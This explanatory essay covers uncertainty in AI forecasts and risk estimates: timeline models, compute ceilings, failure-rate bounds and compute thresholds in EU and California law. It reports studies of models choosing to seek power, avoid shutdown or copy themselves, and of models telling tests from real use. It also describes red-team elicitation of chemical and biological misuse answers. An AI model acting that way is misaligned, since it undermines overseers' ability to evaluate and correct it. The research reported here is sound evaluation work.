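In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agree that many curves fit and blame the poor results from projecting backward largely on a bug. But they defend the superexponential curve and say they should have given it more than its original 45% weight. They argue that growth must become faster than exponential at some point, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. They also expect an AI to need fewer new skills to go from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks than from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

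These arguments are reasonable, but they suggest only that growth will eventually speed up, not when it will or whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. The forecast date depends on those details, and titotal is right that they can't be determined from past data.

The team dealt with the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few smaller fixes of its own. Together, these changes moved one forecaster's median by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Fixing one bug that titotal had found accounted for nine of the 27 months. By the shift formula, a 37-fold error in training compute would move a forecast by the same 27 months.

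When the team replaced the model in December 2025, its central date moved by about five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, one to including the compute needed for experiments, one to revised parameters and one to slower growth in compute and staff. The first two changes were to the model's rules, and they account for about three of the five years. The team says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

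Sarma and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the field as a whole, writing that "parameter sensitivity is extreme" in models that forecast AI from compute. Their main example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates the compute required by analogy with the human brain. Modest changes to its biological assumptions can move the forecast date by decades. They found no systematic independent replication of Cotra's model or of Davidson's. Nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence, because it hasn't arrived. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of this review and that its researchers checked the facts, so the review is more useful for finding the literature than for replacing it.

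METR says that testing its model on the years before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Past data is therefore least able to test the feedback that matters most for the forecast. Outside critics can still find mistakes in code and logic, as two did for *AI 2027* at a cost to the team of only $500 each.

### How to limit a capability claim

A forecast's range should be at least as wide as its inputs require. Suppose that the starting value is accurate within a factor of 3 and the threshold within a factor of 10, both as 90% intervals, and that the errors are independent. At fivefold growth, the date is uncertain by

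√((ln 3)² + (ln 10)²) / ln 5 = 1.6 years

in either direction. If a forecaster with these inputs publishes a 90% interval that is only one year wide, some of the uncertainty is missing. The full interval should be wider than 3.2 years, because this calculation treats the growth rate and the model's rules as certain.

Published error bars can be too narrow as well. According to Convergence Analysis, the Epoch AI researchers found that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points to determine some values in its scaling law as precisely as it claimed, but it probably had about 400. Precision usually improves with the square root of the number of data points, so the error bars were roughly 40 times too narrow. A forecaster who copied those error bars into a simulation would have treated the values as practically certain.

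Forecasters can also widen a range by judgement to allow for mistakes they haven't found. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2030, the model's result, to mid-2032. He moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would happen from 2062 to 2085. Ignoring possible errors in the model would be harder to defend after the problems with the previous model.

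The second way to limit a claim is to make it conditional on stated values. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that show how the outcome changes under different investments or policies. For example:

If the largest training run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and that figure grows fivefold a year, it will pass 10²⁸ FLOP in May 2027. If it grows threefold a year, it will pass that level in spring 2028. An error of a factor of 3 in the starting value moves the May 2027 date by 8 months.

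Anyone who learns the true compute of a 2026 model can update this forecast without rerunning a simulation. If the forecast date is wrong, readers can also see whether the error came from the starting value or the growth rate.

If a conditional forecast turns out wrong, the forecaster can always blame the conditions. People also have to make decisions without knowing which conditions will hold. *AI 2027* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who needs an overall probability that AI will transform the job market before the degree pays off. It is therefore best to publish both the conditional dates and a probability for each set of conditions.

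### A ceiling where no estimate exists

For closed models released in 2026, forecasters often have no estimate of training compute at all. They can still calculate the most that a developer's chips could have delivered. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If it had used every one of them for a single training run of 90 days, at a utilisation of 35%, the run would have taken

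1.7 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 s = 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of chips gives 3.4 to 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For a 90-day run that finished on the last day of 2025, the ceiling is about 16% lower, because OpenAI was still adding chips during the run.

Given this ceiling, OpenAI could not have done a training run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Even if the run had lasted twice as long and used 8-bit numbers throughout, which doubles the peak speed, 1.7 million H100e would have delivered only 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

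A ceiling on training compute also limits how far a secret model could be ahead of the known trend. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025. The ceiling, which assumes OpenAI used all its chips for one hidden model, is just over four times as high, or about 11 months ahead of the trend.

However, the true figure is probably much smaller than the ceiling. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve customers, which by itself lowers the ceiling to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its chips were also spread over many sites, and experiments took most of the research compute in 2024. Using the ceiling as an estimate in a forecast would be a mistake, and so would using the midpoint between zero and the ceiling, since nothing suggests that the true value is near the middle.

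Anyone who quotes the ceiling has to state its assumptions too. At 50% utilisation the ceiling rises to 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of 180 days would double it. The ceiling also applies only to the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so estimating one for a model trained in late 2026 requires a newer chip count.

Most importantly, a ceiling on training compute does not limit capability to a fixed level. If algorithmic efficiency grows between 2-fold and 50-fold a year, Epoch AI's range, then 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP used with methods one year newer is equivalent to between 9 × 10²⁷ and 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP used with the old ones. A model can also do better on hard problems if it uses more compute at inference. A forecaster can therefore use the number of OpenAI's chips to rule out a training run of a certain size, but not to rule out a model with a certain ability.

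## How should uncertain inputs limit what is said about risk?

Analysts estimate how much harm a system could do by multiplying its failure rate by its deployment volume, so a threefold error in volume makes the harm estimate wrong by the same factor. Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. A threefold error there makes no legal difference for most models, but it can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

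### Failure rate times volume

The basic formula is

expected harm per day = failure rate × requests per day × average harm per failure

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 3 in 100,000. Statisticians call that rate the 95% upper bound on *p*, because at any higher rate, more than 95% of such test series would include a failure. After *n* tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*.

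At a billion requests a day, this bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. ChatGPT would reach that volume if its 1.2 billion weekly users averaged about 0.83 requests a day. If outsiders know the volume only to within a factor of 3, the upper bound could be from 10,000 to 90,000 failures a day.

However, 30,000 is not an estimate of how many failures will happen. The next table shows how often models with different failure rates would pass all 100,000 tests.

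| True failure rate | Failures a day at a billion requests | Chance of passing every test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99.9% |

A perfect test result hardly helps to distinguish a model that fails 1,000 times a day from one that fails 10 times. A single best guess requires an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the tests. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the expected rate after the tests is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 failures a day. But few people would have thought a 90% failure rate as plausible as a very low one, and an assumption that favours low rates can give a far smaller number.

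More tests lower the bound, but to bring it down to one failure a day, the developer would need to run 3 billion tests without a failure, as many as the real requests it receives in three days.

The severity of failures is often even less certain than their rate. At 30,000 failures a day, there is a serious case about every 33 days if one failure in a million causes serious damage, and 30 a day if one in a thousand does. Ordinary failures give little evidence about which fraction is closer to the truth, because serious cases are rare among them.

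### When tests differ from real use

The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real requests. Suppose the 100,000 tests are really 1,000 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question. The developer then has only 1,000 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or 3 million failures a day. If reviewers also miss half of all failures, the bound doubles.

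Differences between test questions and real requests can matter even more. If 1 in 100,000 real requests came from someone who wanted help making a weapon, a billion requests a day would include 10,000 such attempts. A test set of 100,000 requests drawn at random from real traffic would include only one on average, and 37% of such test sets would include none. A model that helped with every attempt would still pass those tests.

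A developer can instead test 100,000 dangerous requests. If the model refuses them all, the bound of 3 in 100,000 applies to the 10,000 daily attempts, giving at most 0.3 failures a day. Multiplying the bound by the full billion requests would give 30,000, which is meaningless here because the volume has to count the same kind of request as the tests.

Even then, attackers can try requests that the testers didn't think of. Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish the two. Running more of the same tests wouldn't remove either problem.

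### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared in tests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they studied Anthropic's models.

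For each request, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows. Their method assumes that for the worst of *n* requests, with elicitation probability *p*,

−ln(−ln *p*) = *c* + *d* × ln *n*

where *c* and *d* are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The team estimated the two constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extended the line to larger numbers of requests.

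For example, suppose that the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the worst of 10,000 requests should succeed about once in 460 tries and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A test with 1,000 requests would probably show no failures, but the probabilities estimated from it would give clear warning of failures at larger scale.

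To test the method on misuse, the team had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for larger sets. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating many answers to each request. The table gives the typical error of their method and of a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the test results.

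| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success probability of the worst request | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of requests above a set probability, from 1,000 tests | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 20 times | 320 times |

A 50-fold error is large, but 72% of forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error was below two percentage points. The new method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimates matter because they give developers a false sense of security.

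In a more realistic but smaller test, the team sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts for the worst request were typically within a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were also right about whether its probability would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases.

Jones and colleagues also studied whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant. Their forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, at 14 points against 18, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely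 than not, and these are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

A forecast of the worst request's success probability is less sensitive to volume than the expected number of failures is. In the worked example, tripling the volume from 100,000 to 300,000 requests raises that probability from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 29, while the expected number of failures triples. Good volume data therefore matters more for estimating total harm than for predicting whether some request will break the model.

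The experiments covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, but a billion requests is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000 tests. The team expects the method to work at that scale but hasn't shown that it does. They also drew the test requests and the requests representing deployment from the same source, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts are when attackers adapt or customers find new uses. The method gives good reason to investigate a model that has passed its tests, but not enough evidence to call one safe.

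### Training compute as a legal trigger

Legislators have to decide which models need close attention before failure rates are known, so several laws use training compute to identify them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

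The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
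| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score another model's answers | No |

These rules specify several things that estimators would otherwise have to decide for themselves. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the developer must count the compute for all 100. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Because of the exception for teacher models, more than half of the compute behind a distilled model such as Gemma 3 12B can go uncounted.

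Developers have to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, give the compute to two significant figures and explain their method. The estimate should, in the developer's best judgement, be accurate within 30%. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates are much less precise, so the Commission should receive better figures than forecasters have. Forecasters won't necessarily see them, because developers submit them through a platform that keeps the information confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

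The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose penalties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

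A company that modifies someone else's model can take on the same kind of duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model counts as a systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

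This can produce odd results. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit for a modification is a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model would be well below the limit. If Meta had kept the training compute secret and nobody could estimate it, the same modification would be above the limit.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model initially trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer added 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The definition counts both integer and floating-point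 operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by changing the number format.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers covered by SB 53 must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of outcomes such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to $1 billion in damage.

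New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As a bill, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. That wording matters when evidence is thin, because an upper bound from failure-free tests can show that serious harm remains possible but not that it is probable.

### A borderline model

Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way. The estimate is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but if the logarithm of the error is normally distributed, there is about a 30% chance that the true value is above it. The standard deviation of the log error is ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.67, and the threshold is ln(10/7) = 0.36 above the estimate on the log scale, or 0.53 standard deviations.

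The same calculation for other levels of precision gives the following results.

| 90% interval around 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| 1.3 times either way | 1% |
| 3 times either way | 30% |
| 10 times either way | 40% |
| 31 times either way | 43% |

When a model's training compute is estimated very roughly, the chance that it exceeds a threshold is close to 50%. Describing such a model only as "below the threshold" would be misleading, and a list of models above the threshold leaves out similar doubts. For example, Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its known training cost and a cloud company's prices. If that estimate is right within a factor of 3, there is only a 56% chance that the model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

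Adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold gives a better count than sorting every model into "above" or "below". If each of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out in mid-2025 had a 30% chance of being above the threshold, we would expect about seven of them to be. Some of the 33 models on its main list would probably be below it. Regulators can use such a count to plan staffing, but they need the developer's own records to decide what the law requires of a particular model.

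### How well does compute indicate danger?

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they can be applied before a model is trained. Developers reserve chips before they start training, so they can tell a regulator that a large model is coming before anyone can test it. Compute is also a single number that developers can calculate fairly easily, and others can check it against evidence of chip and electricity use. A threshold based on test results could not be applied until the model was finished, and a developer could influence the result by choosing how hard to try on the test.

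But checking is far from perfect. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. Outsiders' estimates aren't always good enough either, since the two for GPT-4.5 fall on opposite sides of California's compute threshold.

The link between compute and danger is also weak. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose at a tenth of that compute, but this one is too narrow to qualify.

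Models trained with less compute than a threshold can also become more dangerous as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers can match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. If it grows tenfold a year, they need only 10²³ FLOP. Developers can therefore soon reach the same level of ability without passing a fixed threshold.

Inference adds to the problem because the legal count covers making a model but not using it, so the count stays the same when a developer lets a small model reason for longer or runs many more copies of it. The European Commission acknowledges in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Under the harm formula, a weaker model with a billion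 users could easily do more damage than a stronger one with a thousand. The California Legislature similarly concedes in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

Fixed thresholds also catch more models over time. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast, but the regulator would need to know the size of that run. If Grok 4 were the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's main estimate but 2.6 × 10²⁵ by the low end of the hardware estimate, so a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side.

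The EU's rules allow for some of these weaknesses. The Commission can change the compute threshold, add other criteria and designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, though it doesn't reliably show which are more dangerous.

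### Precaution or waiting for evidence

When the evidence is uncertain, a regulator can act on the possibility of serious harm or wait until the harm is better understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because early measures may not work and waiting may leave society exposed to the harm.

Precaution is wasteful if regulators treat every upper bound as a forecast. At a billion requests a day, a model that never fails would still have an upper bound of 30,000 daily failures after 100,000 tests. If regulators demanded proof of less than one failure a day at that volume, developers would need billions of tests to provide it. Precaution near a compute threshold also wastes effort. If a regulator investigated ten models that each had a 30% chance of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, an average of seven investigations would be unnecessary.

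Checking a model may be worthwhile even if it probably falls below the threshold. If a check costs €1 million and missing a model above the threshold would lead to an expected loss of €10 million, a 30% chance that the model is above it justifies the check, because the expected loss from not checking is €3 million. The €10 million is hard to estimate because passing the threshold doesn't make a model dangerous. The regulator also needs to know how often large models cause harm and how much of that harm a check would prevent.

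Real use produces evidence quickly, but waiting for that evidence means letting the failures happen. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures on the first day. That may be acceptable for wrong answers about train times, but even one case of help with a biological weapon could be too many, and the evidence would come too late to prevent it.

Existing laws combine the two approaches in different proportions. The EU leans towards precaution. A developer that contests its model's classification must supply the evidence, and must meet the extra obligations while the Commission decides. It can't avoid classification by citing its safeguards. California focuses more on collecting evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for future regulation.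 An analysis for the California Assembly calls the law, SB 53, "very light-touch", and it is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Transparency is less burdensome than strict controls, but reports alone don't stop a dangerous release.

Developers can also gather evidence by releasing a model in stages. Suppose the developer with 100,000 clean tests first releases the model to 1% of traffic, or 10 million requests a day. Under the existing bound of 3 failures in 100,000 requests, the developer should expect at most 300 failures that day. If none occur, the bound falls to 3 in 10 million, and the maximum expected at full volume falls from 30,000 failures a day to 300. This works only if the developer notices failures, the first users resemble later ones and no single failure is catastrophic.

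Whichever approach they take, people who publish risk estimates should state what the evidence cannot settle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does this by giving a range for the growth of algorithmic efficiency instead of a single value, and it leaves the choice of policy to governments. For a failure rate, a suitably limited statement would be:

Reviewers found no harmful answers in 100,000 independent tests drawn from last month's requests. If future requests are similar and the reviewers missed nothing, the 95% upper bound is 3 harmful answers per 100,000 requests, or 30,000 a day at a billion requests a day.

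Readers can double the last figure if they learn that the service handles 2 billion requests a day, and double it again if they learn that the reviewers miss half of all harmful answers.
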